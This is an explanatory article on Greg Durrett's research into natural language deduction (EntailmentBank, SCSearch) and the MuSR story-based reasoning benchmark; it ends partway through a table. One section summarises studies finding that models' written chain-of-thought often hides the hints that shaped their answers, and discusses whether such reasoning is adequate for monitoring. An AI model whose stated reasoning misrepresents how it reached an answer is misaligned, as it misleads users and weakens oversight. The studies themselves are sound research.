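# Greg Durrett's work on natural language deduction and the MuSR reasoning benchmark

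## What is natural language deduction, and why make a model's reasoning inspectable?

Natural language deduction means drawing conclusions from ordinary sentences and writing each conclusion as another ordinary sentence. Formal logic is similar but uses symbols, which computers handle well. Sentences are harder because people can word the same fact in many ways and leave much unsaid.

Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works on this problem, is an associate professor at New York University and taught at the University of Texas at Austin from 2017 to 2025. Durrett's group studies how to use large language models to reason about knowledge in text. Two of its projects are SCSearch (2022), a system that proves a statement by combining sentences two at a time, and MuSR (2023), a test made of long stories that take several steps of commonsense reasoning to solve.

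The basic relation in this field is entailment. One statement entails another if a reader who accepts the first must accept the second. The sentences a system receives as evidence are its premises, and the statement it tries to derive from them is the goal. Suppose the premises are these:

- The library closes at six on Sundays.
- Today is Sunday.
- Maya's train gets in at seven this evening.

The goal is "The library will be closed when Maya's train gets in." No single premise entails it, but the two sentences about Sunday together entail "The library closes at six today". That sentence and the one about the train then entail the goal. Drawn as a diagram, this proof in plain sentences is called an entailment tree. The goal is at the top, and each conclusion follows from the statements directly below it. The sentence about closing at six is not among the premises, so a system has to write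 it, and a reader who doubts the answer can check whether it holds.

Strictly speaking, the proof also depends on the library not reopening at half past six. Proofs in everyday language leave many such assumptions unstated, so researchers usually require only a conclusion that "a person would typically infer".

### EntailmentBank

Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) followed that looser wording in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, which introduced EntailmentBank, the first large collection of such proofs. Three student annotators took grade-school science questions with known answers and turned each question and answer into a single statement. They then built a tree beneath it from a stock of science facts, adding any that were missing, and a second person reviewed every step. Each tree took about twenty minutes, and the whole collection took about 600 paid hours. Durrett's group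 later trained and tested SCSearch on EntailmentBank.

EntailmentBank contains 1,840 trees and 5,881 steps. The average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps, though half the trees have only one or two steps and the longest has 17. A typical step starts from "when a light wave hits a reflective object, the light wave will be reflected" and "a mirror is a kind of reflective object", and concludes that a light wave hitting a mirror will be reflected. The steps are small because the annotators aimed to include everything a young child would need to follow the answer.

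### The case for steps a reader can check

A model that outputs only a verdict, "entailed" or "not entailed", gives its user no reasoning to check. Durrett and three co-authors start from this problem in *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions* (Bostrom, Sprague et al., 2022), which introduced SCSearch. They call such models black boxes and argue that users can neither understand them nor adapt to their strengths and weaknesses.

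One remedy is to have the model write out the proof. Dalvi and colleagues tried this with an end-to-end model, which reads all the premises and the goal and writes the whole proof tree in one pass. When the model received exactly the sentences it needed, its tree completely matched the annotators' tree for 35% of the test questions. This somewhat understates its accuracy, because a proof can often take more than one shape. When people graded 50 of the trees by hand, they accepted 58%. With irrelevant sentences mixed in, the rate of complete matches fell to 26%.

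The errors are more informative than the scores. Dalvi and colleagues took 100 individual steps from imperfect trees and classified the failures. In 47% of the failures, the conclusion did not follow from the step's own inputs because the model had used information from elsewhere in the text. Another 41% repeated an input sentence.

Bostrom and colleagues attribute this to the design of end-to-end models. An end-to-end model is given the goal at the start, and its training encourages it to reach that goal without requiring sound steps. It can therefore skip steps, or combine unrelated premises and present the result as a proof. They also trained a version that outputs its true-or-false verdict before the tree, so the tree cannot have produced the verdict.

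A user therefore needs a faithful explanation, one that reflects how the model actually reached its answer. The SCSearch paper takes this standard from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, meaning how convincing people find an explanation, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it.

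Jacovi and Goldberg's cautions about explanations also apply to Durrett's work. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. A system described as inherently interpretable still has to pass the same tests as any other. And because every explanation simplifies, they prefer measuring degrees of faithfulness to asking for a yes or no. A reader of an entailment tree can therefore judge whether a step is valid, but needs knowledge of the system's design, or an experiment, to establish that the answer depended on that step.

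### Evidence that written explanations can mislead

In 2022, an easier way to get an explanation was to ask the model for one. Chain-of-thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer, had already raised scores on arithmetic and other program-like tasks. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) tested whether it also worked for reasoning about text. They gave four models (OPT, GPT-3, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002) 250 test questions from each of three datasets. SYNTH is a set of artificial puzzles about who knows whom. AdvHotpot has questions that need facts from two paragraphs, with misleading paragraphs added. E-SNLI asks whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

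The gains in accuracy were mostly modest. Writing an explanation before answering raised InstructGPT's accuracy from 54.8% to 58.5% on SYNTH and from 53.2% to 58.2% on AdvHotpot, but lowered it by 15 points on E-SNLI. Only text-davinci-002 improved clearly on all three datasets, with its accuracy on SYNTH rising from 72.0% to 86.9%.

Ye and Durrett then graded the explanations, counting one as factual if it agreed with the text the model had received and as consistent if it entailed the model's answer. When InstructGPT answered the SYNTH puzzles first and explained afterwards, 95% of its explanations were consistent but only 52% were factual, so nearly half supported the answer with claims that did not agree with the text. Asking for the explanation first raised the factual share to 73% but lowered the consistent share to 65%.

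One AdvHotpot question asks how many chapters the most famous manga by Yōko Shōji has. The model correctly named the manga, *Seito Shokun!*, but said it has 64 chapters. The text gives 24 for that title, and the 64 comes from a different title in one of the misleading paragraphs. Nothing in the wording of the explanation would warn a reader of the mistake. Ye and Durrett worried that fluent, convincing English like this can lead users to believe a wrong answer.

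Bad explanations were still useful. In 80% of AdvHotpot examples, InstructGPT either gave a factual explanation and a right answer or got both wrong. On SYNTH, where a program can check every sentence against the text, the researchers went through the model's top five answers in order and chose the first with a factual explanation. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. All four models are now obsolete and the percentages are dated, but the method still makes sense because an explanation becomes valuable once something outside the model can check it.

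An explanation can be true and support the answer without being faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached that answer. Later researchers tested faithfulness by experiment, often by giving the model a hint that suggests an answer, seeing whether its answer changes, and then checking whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applied this test to two reasoning models, which produce a long chain-of-thought by default. It reported that when the hint had influenced the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1.

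Planted hints are artificial, but Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models without them in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, using 4,834 pairs of opposite yes-or-no questions. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it did not compare hemispheres, reasoned that "south of" means little between continents, and wrongly answered no. Each argument looks passable on its own, so a reader may not notice the inconsistency without comparing them.

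Such pairs made up 13% of the total for the worst model, GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These rates aren't directly comparable to the 25% and 39%, which cover only cases where a hint had already changed the answer, but they suggest that the better reasoning models of early 2025 seldom gave contradictory answers of this kind on questions without hints. Arcuschin and colleagues also acknowledge that part of the effect could occur because a question's wording changes which facts a model recalls.

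Researchers disagree about how much a user should conclude from all this. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, think this is the wrong standard. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), they argue that developers who monitor a model need only enough information to catch problems, not a record of every influence on it, and their experiments suggest that the written reasoning may supply enough. They would treat the reasoning as a scratchpad the model uses when a task takes memory or planning, not as an account of its own thinking.

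In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the hint test because an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. They sampled many explanations per question from three small models and estimated the chance that at least one of sixteen explanations would mention a hint attributed to a Stanford professor. The chance was close to 90% for one model and under 50% for the other two. Extra samples barely helped when the hint was in the formatting or metadata. These results are a fair but modest correction to the most pessimistic readings, since a user normally sees only one explanation.

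The Anthropic team noted that the models in its tests did not need the written reasoning to answer the questions. This caveat matters for Durrett's approach because if a model can reach the answer without the text, the text may not reflect how it did so. One response is to build a system that must derive its conclusion from the written steps.

### Training a model on single deductions

Durrett's group began working on this a year before SCSearch, with a model that performs one deduction at a time. *Flexible Generation of Natural Language Deductions* (Bostrom, Zhao et al., 2021) describes ParaPattern, a way to train such a model without paying people to write examples. Neat worked deductions are rare in ordinary text, so the group made them from Wikipedia.

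A program first searched 112 million sentences for grammatical patterns such as "X such as Y", which implies that Y is a kind of X. A template split each match into premises and a conclusion. A sentence like "Cryptographic systems such as RSA let people exchange messages securely" would yield the premises "RSA is a cryptographic system" and "Cryptographic systems let people exchange messages securely", with the conclusion "RSA lets people exchange messages securely." A paraphrasing model then reworded the premises but not the conclusion, so that the trained model could not rely on fixed phrasing.

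The authors call this operation substitution. They built a second model for contraposition, which turns "Pesticides that contain DDT have harmful effects on birds" into "Pesticides that do not have harmful effects on birds do not contain DDT." The version of the substitution data that Bostrom and colleagues reused for SCSearch in 2022 had about 120,000 examples. They describe the data as semi-synthetic, meaning that a machine rearranged real sentences to produce it.

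On test sentences that the authors wrote by hand, 87% of ParaPattern's substitution conclusions and 80% of its contrapositions were valid. Without the paraphrasing stage, the figures fell to 55% and 38%, so much of the accuracy depended on the rewording. On EntailmentBank steps of the substitution type, the model reached 85%, matching a model trained on EntailmentBank. That comparison covers only about 40 steps, which one author graded without knowing which model had written each conclusion. Across all types of step, ParaPattern trailed the EntailmentBank-trained model, 57% to 69%, as one would expect of a model that had learned a single operation.

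This model receives only its premises, without a goal to reach or a verdict to justify. This matters for checking its reasoning because, although the model can still draw a bad conclusion, it cannot skew a step towards an answer it has not been given. In SCSearch, the model that writes the steps also receives only premises.

The concern behind this work remained after newer models replaced the ones that prompted it. In the abstract for a February 2025 talk at the University of Chicago, Durrett wrote that language models can combine sources, derive new conclusions and explain them to users, but not reliably. According to the abstract, they hallucinate facts and "convincingly state incorrect deductions".

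## How does the 2022 system build a proof, and can a reader trust it?

SCSearch builds an entailment tree by combining statements two at a time until one of its conclusions entails the goal. Three neural networks share the work. A heuristic scores each pair of statements for how useful it would be to combine them, the step model reads a pair and writes what follows from it, and an entailment judge estimates whether that conclusion entails the goal. An ordinary program connects them in a loop:

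1. Put every pair of premises in a queue.
2. Take out the pair with the highest score from the heuristic.
3. Have the step model write a conclusion from that pair.
4. If the entailment judge finds that the conclusion entails the goal, stop. The steps that led to it form the tree.
5. Otherwise, pair the conclusion with every premise and every earlier conclusion, add those pairs to the queue and return to step 2.

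The search gives up after 20 rounds of this loop.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the three premises about Maya and the library come with a fourth, "The library has a garden." Four premises make six pairs. If the heuristic ranks the two sentences about Sunday highest, the step model can write "The library closes at six today." This does not entail the goal, "The library will be closed when Maya's train gets in", so the search continues. Five of the original pairs remain, and the new conclusion forms four more with the premises, so the queue now holds nine. If the heuristic then ranks the new conclusion and the sentence about the train highest, the next conclusion can match the goal, and the search ends with a two-step tree that leaves out the premise about the garden.

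With 25 premises, the search starts with 300 pairs but still has only 20 rounds, so the ranking matters a great deal. If the search worked through the pairs in order, it would use up its rounds before combining any of its own conclusions with anything.

### The three networks

The heuristic is a 350-million-parameter version of DeBERTa, a language model suited to classifying text. Bostrom and colleagues trained it to distinguish between pairs of statements from real EntailmentBank steps and pairs in which they had replaced one statement with a random one. It also takes the goal as input, so it can favour pairs likely to help with this proof.

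The step model is T5, a 3-billion-parameter model that turns one text into another. The group trained it on the ParaPattern data and then on 2,762 steps from EntailmentBank.

The entailment judge is another DeBERTa model, and the system counts a goal as proved when the model's probability of entailment is above 0.81. The group preferred missed proofs to false ones. On 150 conclusions labelled by three people, 95.8% of the entailments the model predicted were correct, but it found only 65.7% of the real ones. For example, it missed that "Sugar is soluble in water" entails "Sugar cubes will dissolve in water when they are combined." The labellers found these cases hard too, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

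### How often SCSearch reached the goal

The experiments used EntailmentBank's test questions in two versions. In Task 1 the system received only the 2 to 15 premises in the annotators' tree. In Task 2 it received 25 premises, including distractors. The researchers paired each valid goal with an invalid one from another question with similar wording, and checked by hand that the premises did not support the invalid goal.

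| System | Valid goals reached, Task 1 | Valid goals reached, Task 2 | AUROC, Task 1 | AUROC, Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search (pairs in order) | 33.5% | 5.3% | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Ranking by shared words, including the goal's | 31.7% | 26.5% | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Learned heuristic without the goal | 28.2% | 7.9% | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Learned heuristic with the goal | 45.0% | 47.4% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
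| SCSearch (the same, plus ParaPattern training) | 48.8% | 52.9% | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| End-to-end classifier | 100% (by its own verdict) | 100% (by its own verdict) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Once distractors were added, success depended mostly on whether a method had access to the goal. In Task 2, a method that counted shared words, including words shared with the goal, reached more than three times as many goals as a trained network that did not receive the goal. SCSearch did slightly better in Task 2 than in Task 1, perhaps because the added sentences sometimes offered another way to prove the goal. Its success rates are underestimates because the entailment judge misses about a third of real entailments.

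AUROC is the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen valid goal higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect system gets 1. The end-to-end classifier's AUROC was clearly higher. It had been trained on this task, with invalid goals in its training data. Even so, a user who wanted only a verdict would have done better with the classifier, although it is harder to inspect.

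The researchers also tried to separate valid from invalid goals using only the end-to-end model's confidence in the trees it wrote. The AUROC fell to 0.57 and 0.62, which means the model's confidence was about the same for invalid goals as for valid ones.

Bostrom and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that their design is "unable to hallucinate trees for invalid goals". An AUROC of 0.85 means that the invalid goal scored higher in roughly 15% of random pairings of a valid and an invalid goal. A search can also produce 20 conclusions, and mistakenly approving any one of them ends the search with a false proof.

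### How many of the steps are valid

SCSearch's advantage is the quality of its steps. The researchers drew 100 steps from each of three systems in Task 2 and shuffled them. Three annotators, who did not know which system had written each step, judged whether its conclusion followed from its inputs with minimal extra knowledge. They accepted 82.3% of SCSearch's steps and 65.0% of the end-to-end model's. Without the ParaPattern training, SCSearch's figure was 74.0%.

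About half of the 17-point gain therefore came with extra training data that the end-to-end model did not have. The full gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But with only 100 steps per system, each half has a standard error of about six points, so the experiment is too small to separate the effect of the search design from that of the data.

The percentages also depend on what counts as valid. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, argue that research on entailment trees never had a clear standard for valid steps, and that a single yes-or-no question produces noisy labels. In two earlier sets of such labels, annotators agreed on 70% and 61% of steps. Weir and colleagues had annotators use more than 30 written conditions to rate relevance, redundancy and sufficiency from 1 to 5, along with factual accuracy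 for the science questions. Agreement rose to 79% with this method, and only 27% of the steps that ChatGPT and GPT-4 proposed met the standard.

That 27% isn't comparable with SCSearch's 82.3%, because the steps came from different models and some of them supported wrong answers. Still, a stricter rubric might well lower SCSearch's figure. SCSearch's annotators agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.72), so I would trust the order of the systems more than the exact percentages.

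A proof needs every step to be right, so small differences in step validity add up. If each step is valid with probability *v*, and errors are equally likely anywhere in a tree, a tree of *n* steps is free of errors with probability *v* to the power *n*. Bostrom and colleagues averaged this over all the trees in a dataset:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} v^{|T_i|}$$

Here |D| is the number of trees and |T_i| is the number of steps in tree *i*. For a three-step tree, the chance of no errors is 0.82³, or about 0.55, for SCSearch and 0.65³, or about 0.27, for the end-to-end model. For a ten-step tree, SCSearch's chance falls to about 0.14. Across the dataset, the researchers estimated that about 58% of SCSearch's trees and 35% of the end-to-end model's would contain no errors. They calculated these shares from the per-step rates rather than by checking whole trees, and the true shares would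 be higher if errors cluster in a few trees.

### What goes wrong

The step model sometimes combines statements that do not belong together, an error Bostrom and colleagues call indiscriminate unification. Given "Earthquake can change the earth's surface" and the clumsy definition "In a short amount of time is similar to rapidly", it concluded "Earthquake changes the earth's surface rapidly." Neither premise includes how fast the surface changes. The model had no training examples in which the right response was to conclude nothing.

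Errors also compound. The step model combined a garbled statement about offspring inheriting a scar "on both knees except not both knees" with another about inheriting a scar from parents, and wrote "Parents will inherit a scar on both knees." It rarely reversed a relationship like this unless one of its inputs was already bad.

The entailment judge can approve invalid inferences as well as reject valid ones. For example, it accepted that a new moon on June 30 entails that the *next* new moon is on June 30, which assumes there isn't an earlier one.

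### Does the tree show how the system reasoned?

Bostrom and colleagues write that the tree "faithfully reflects the system's reasoning process". A high proportion of valid steps cannot establish this because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation.

The design supports part of the claim. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, built a similar system at DeepMind and defined its requirements. A chain of reasoning is connected if every step uses only the given statements or earlier conclusions, and valid if every conclusion also follows from its inputs. SCSearch's program guarantees that its trees are connected but not that they are valid. Creswell and Shanahan likewise guarantee validity only on the assumption that their inference model makes no mistakes.

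The verdict also depends on the written steps, because the entailment model compares a derived conclusion with the goal. SCSearch therefore has to derive at least one conclusion before it can report a proof. The step model never receives the goal and derives each conclusion from two sentences the reader can see, so a reader who finds a bad step knows where the reasoning failed. In an end-to-end model, any premise or the goal itself could have caused the error.

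Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested a similar principle on a larger language model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3. They had it split a question into sub-questions, answer each in a separate context without the original question, and then combine the answers. When they inserted mistakes into the reasoning, the final answer changed 33.6% of the time, against 9.6% for ordinary chain-of-thought, so the model was relying more on its written reasoning. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 81.8%. This is good evidence for keeping the goal away from individual steps, but it comes from a different system, and the SCSearch paper included no comparable experiment.

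The system uses the goal to choose which pairs of sentences to try first, but the tree doesn't show why it chose them. The tree also omits failed steps, although a developer could keep a record of them. More importantly, each network is still opaque. The tree shows which two sentences the step model received, but not how it used them. T5 could ignore one of them and write something it had learned in training.

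A part of a system can fail to do its assigned job even when the system's final answer is correct. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues studied networks made of modules with names such as "find" and "filter". One network correctly determined whether all the dogs in a picture were black, even though its "find" module had missed a dog. That module had taken over some of the filtering, so its output no longer matched its name. The researchers traced such failures to training the modules only on final answers. SCSearch avoids this particular cause because its developers trained each part separately on its own task.

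So the claim holds for the sequence of steps from premises to conclusion, but not for how the system produces each step or why the search chose that sequence. The sequence is probably the most useful part for a user who wants to check an argument.

Yang, Deng and Chen (2022), in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, object that a step model that can't see the goal tends to write many valid but irrelevant conclusions. Their system shows the step model the goal and uses a separate verifier, which reads only a step's premises and conclusion, to catch conclusions that the premises don't support. A proof scores only as high as its lowest-scoring step. On EntailmentBank with distractors, the system got 33.3% of proofs correct, up from the previous best of 27.7%. A proof counts as correct here only if it matches the annotators' tree, so these figures can't be compared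 with SCSearch's 52.9%.

More recent work trains a single model to carry out the search in the text it generates. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) taught small Llama models to imitate A\*, a classic search method that ranks options by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. An answer counted only if the entire proof was correct. On ProofWriter, a set of artificial logic problems, a 3-billion-parameter model rose from about 0% to as high as 93.5%, above the 79.6% of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. These problems have an exact logical form that a program can check, which the looser sentences in EntailmentBank lack.

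### Guessing missing premises

SCSearch needs every premise at the start, but people usually leave some unstated. In *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information*, Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues (2022) extended it to work backwards from the goal as well as forwards from the premises. A second step model takes a conclusion and one premise and generates a possible missing premise. Given "A reptile does not have fur" and the goal that animals in the groups bird and reptile do not have fur, it generates "Birds do not have fur."

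Many different guesses can fit, so the system checks each one by combining it with the known premise and running the forward step model. It keeps the guess only if the model produces the original conclusion. It checks forward steps in a similar way, by trying to recover their inputs. The bird example passed this check but should have failed, because it lacks a premise that birds and reptiles are taxonomic groups.

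To test the system outside elementary science, the researchers wrote Everyday Norms: Why Not?, a set of 100 entailment trees about whether someone should do something in an everyday situation. The trees combine facts about the situation with stated norms, for example that stealing is wrong, and average 4.71 steps. They are meant to test reasoning from given norms, and the researchers do not claim that the system can make moral judgements.

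Each test removed one premise and measured how often the system recovered it. Validation made the steps much better, but the system recovered far fewer premises. In the highest-ranked proofs that recovered the premise, annotators accepted 87.0% of steps with validation and 52.8% without it. With validation, however, the recovery rate fell from 39% to 14% on full EntailmentBank trees and from 13% to 2% on Everyday Norms.

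An end-to-end model recovered more premises (56% and 21%), but partly by guessing from patterns in the data. It still recovered 32% of the EntailmentBank premises when it wasn't given the goal. In one case it correctly supplied "The moon orbits the earth" even though none of its input sentences mentioned the moon.

### Searching with sums of vectors

The heuristic in SCSearch runs a neural network on every pair of statements, which takes a lot of computation as the number of premises grows. Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Additivity for Planning of Natural Language Proofs*, tried a faster method based on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence. They computed an embedding for each statement, added the embeddings of each pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely the sum matched the direction of the goal's embedding.

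This works if embeddings have a property the researchers call deductive additivity, meaning that the sum of two premises' embeddings lies closer to the embedding of a conclusion the premises entail than to those of statements they do not entail. Standard embeddings had this property to some extent. Correct pairs were usually easy to tell from random ones, but pairs with one correct and one irrelevant premise often looked nearly as good. These half-right pairs far outnumber the correct ones, so they can easily mislead a search.

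As a result, SCSearch's original heuristic remained well ahead. It proved 61% of the EntailmentBank goals and 86% of those in Everyday Norms, while the three embedding methods proved 44–49% and 41–46%. BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, managed 43% and 48%. (The system could write five conclusions per step here, so the 61% isn't comparable with the earlier 52.9%.)

BM25's success suggests that wording alone is enough to find the right premises in nearly half of these problems. BM25 did much worse on a new set of single deductions covering fourteen kinds of reasoning, where the best embedding method slightly outperformed SCSearch's heuristic. Sprague and colleagues suspect that the existing datasets favour the kinds of reasoning SCSearch is good at.

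## How does MuSR turn a reasoning problem into a story?

*MuSR* (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2023 the best language models could "quite easily" solve EntailmentBank and Everyday Norms, two datasets that Durrett's group had used to test SCSearch. The models could do so even without using the facts that came with each problem, so the datasets revealed little about how well they reasoned from a text.

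EntailmentBank also lists its premises as separate sentences, the format SCSearch requires. In a story, the evidence for one conclusion may be scattered over several paragraphs, and some of what the reader needs is unstated. Sprague and colleagues note that search systems like SCSearch cannot handle such text.

MuSR, short for Multistep Soft Reasoning, was designed to test whether a model can do multistep soft reasoning, which relies on unstated common sense and likelihood as well as strict logical rules. A detective who decides that a jealous rival had a motive for murder is using soft reasoning, since most jealous people never kill anyone.

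The MuSR paper compares eleven earlier datasets on five properties: natural text, a need for commonsense, several steps of reasoning, a record of the intermediate conclusions, and resistance to simple rule-based programs. None has all five. In bAbI, for example, a program fills in sentence templates, so another program can work out the patterns. SocialIQA asks about everyday social situations but does not require a chain of conclusions.

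The nearest match was *True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022), a set of 191 detective puzzles from a website of short mysteries written by people. It lacked only a record of the reasoning from the clues to the culprit. People solve just 47% of the puzzles on average, so a model's wrong answer is also hard to interpret.

### Starting from the answer

The MuSR authors worked in the opposite direction from SCSearch, starting with the answer and generating evidence for it. A program first chooses a set of facts, *F*, that settles the answer. A second program, Φ, must be able to compute the answer *a* to each question *q* from those facts alone:

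$$\Phi(F, q) = a$$

Each problem therefore has a definite answer before GPT-4, the model that writes the stories, produces a word of the plot.

In a murder mystery, the murderer is the suspect who has a means (access to the weapon), a motive and an opportunity (access to the crime scene). The program creates two suspects and picks one at random as the murderer. The innocent suspect gets two of the three, plus a "suspicious fact" unrelated to the crime. In one published example, someone kills a young man named Mack with nunchaku, a martial-arts weapon, at a bungee-jumping site. The suspects are Mackenzie and Ana.

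| | Mackenzie | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Owns nunchaku and trains with them | None |
| Motive | Is jealous that Mack won a promotion | Mack ridiculed Ana's religion |
| Opportunity | Was at the site during the murder | Travelled to the site with Mack |
| Suspicious fact | None | Keeps a car obsessively clean |

GPT-4 then expands each of these facts into a reasoning tree. Every deduction combines story facts, which the narrative must include, with a commonsense fact, which the narrative leaves out. For example, "Mackenzie owns nunchaku" follows from the story facts that someone saw Mackenzie buying nunchaku and that nunchaku turned up in Mackenzie's house. The commonsense fact is that a person who buys a weapon and is later found with it owns it. GPT-4 repeats the process on the new facts until the tree reaches a set depth.

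Without checks, GPT-4 might put the conclusion itself among the clues. The program therefore runs validators, most of them simple keyword searches, to reject deductions that do this kind of thing. In a branch about means, a validator rejects any deduction that mentions motive, opportunity, or something closely related, such as the crime scene. GPT-4 then gets up to three more attempts. If those all fail, the program cuts the branch off and puts the unexpanded fact in the story.

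In the last stage, GPT-4 turns the story facts into prose, with a separate chapter for each suspect. It is instructed not to say that a suspect has a motive and not to connect the clues for the reader. In a separate prompt, GPT-4 checks that each fact follows from the finished mystery and asks for a rewrite if one does not. The program then joins the chapters into a story of about 900 words.

To solve the bungee mystery, a reader has to reconstruct enough of the two trees to see that nothing connects Ana with the weapon. The trees are not fully consistent. Ana's opportunity rests partly on records showing nobody else at the site that day, while the case against Mackenzie relies on witnesses who saw Mackenzie there. GPT-4 expanded each suspect's tree separately, and the finished story contains both the records and Mackenzie's admission of being there. The inconsistency does not change the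 answer, because Ana still has no means.

MuSR also includes a second version of each mystery in which the other suspect is guilty. It reuses most of the existing trees and needs only two new ones. This saves work, but it means that the 250 mysteries are not all independent problems.

### Object placements and team allocations

MuSR has 756 problems in three domains: 250 murder mysteries, 256 object placements and 250 team allocations. On average, each requires 10 or 11 steps and six to nine unstated commonsense facts.

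An object placement problem asks where a character would look for an item. People in the story make three moves in total, involving two items. Each onlooker has a 33% chance of seeing each move, and the answer is the last place the character knew the item to be. The reasoning trees explain why someone did or did not notice a move, and validators keep the items and their locations out of those explanations.

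One story takes place in a recording studio, where the earphones start in the booth. Emma moves them to the producer's desk while Danny is talking to a visitor who blocks the view. At this point Danny would still look for them in the booth. Later, Danny carries a notebook to the same desk and notices the earphones there, so the correct answer is that Danny would look on the desk.

A team allocation asks how to divide three people between two tasks, with one person working alone and the other two together. The program gives each person a skill score of 0, 1 or 2 for each task and gives each pair a teamwork score on the same scale. The best allocation has the highest total:

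$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\,[\text{skill}(a) + \text{teamwork}(a)]$$

Take an invented example in which a café manager has to staff the till and the kitchen:

- Asha scores 2 at the till and 0 in the kitchen.
- Ben scores 0 at the till and 1 in the kitchen.
- Cleo scores 1 at the till and 2 in the kitchen.
- As pairs, Asha and Ben score 0, Asha and Cleo score 1, and Ben and Cleo score 2.

| Till | Kitchen | Skill | Teamwork | Total |
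|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Ben and Cleo | 2 + 1 + 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Asha and Cleo | Ben | 2 + 1 + 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Asha and Ben | Cleo | 2 + 0 + 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Ben and Cleo | Asha | 0 + 1 + 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | Asha and Cleo | 0 + 0 + 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cleo | Asha and Ben | 1 + 0 + 1 | 0 | 2 |

Asha should work alone at the till. The winning total of 7 beats the next best by 2, the smallest margin MuSR allows. MuSR requires this gap because the story replaces the numbers with anecdotes, which readers will not all judge the same way. Ben's score of 0 at the till, for example, might become an anecdote about him losing patience with customers.

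The margin helps in a published example about a zoo. The right answer is to have Alex and Mia clean the exhibits and put Olivia, who is afraid of wild animals, in charge of the animals. All three are bad at caring for animals, and this allocation makes good use of Alex and Mia. Two facts in the reasoning tree show that Alex is an acceptable cleaner, but GPT-4 left both out of the story. A reader who therefore scores Alex's cleaning as 0 instead of 1 still reaches the right answer, although the margin shrinks from 2 to 1.

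### Can people solve the stories?

If GPT-4 leaves out a clue or contradicts itself, the answer in the program may no longer match the story. Sprague and colleagues checked for this by having people solve 34 murder mysteries, 40 object placements and 34 team allocations. Three people attempted each problem, with instructions for solving that type. The majority answer was correct for 94.1% of the mysteries, 95.0% of the object placements and 100% of the team allocations, while individual answers were correct 92.1%, 90.0% and 95.1% of the time, respectively. Because the majority did better than the average person, Sprague and colleagues attribute many of the individual mistakes to inattention.

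These scores are high enough to show that most of the stories can be solved, but the sample is small. The majority answer was correct for 32 of the 34 mysteries, which is compatible with a true rate from about 81% to 98%, so 94.1% is only a rough estimate of the ceiling for the whole set.

Four of the seven annotators had co-written the paper and knew how the puzzles worked, though the other three learned much of this from the instructions. Those three were undergraduates who had not seen the data before, and one of them had the best overall score, so inside knowledge probably does not explain the result. The researchers had tried to recruit a wider group through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Many workers did very badly in the qualifying rounds, and the researchers suspected that ChatGPT had written many of the workers' justifications.

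Durrett and his coauthors also tested whether simple rules could find the answer without reasoning. Choosing the suspect with the longest chapter solved 50.0% of the murder mysteries, exactly the rate expected by chance. They had added the suspicious facts partly to keep the murderer from getting the longer description. Choosing the most frequently mentioned location solved 35.9% of the object placements, against 24.6% by chance. They call both results near random, but with 256 problems, a gap of 11 points is far too large to be luck. The rule works on the studio story, for example, because the producer's desk is mentioned more often than the booth or the piano. A model that scores in the thirties on object placements may be doing little more than counting mentions of each location. They report no such rule for team allocations.

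### What the chapters and validators contribute

Durrett and his coauthors also tested whether they needed such an elaborate procedure. When they simply asked GPT-4 for a mystery, it wrote short stories that closely resembled one another, some of which could be solved from accidental clues. They then generated 25 examples per domain with parts of the full procedure removed. GPT-4 judged how many of the planned facts each story contained and tried to solve it.

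| Version | Facts kept, murder mysteries | GPT-4 accuracy, murder mysteries | Facts kept, object placements | GPT-4 accuracy, object placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trees only | 67% | 60% | 83% | 78% |
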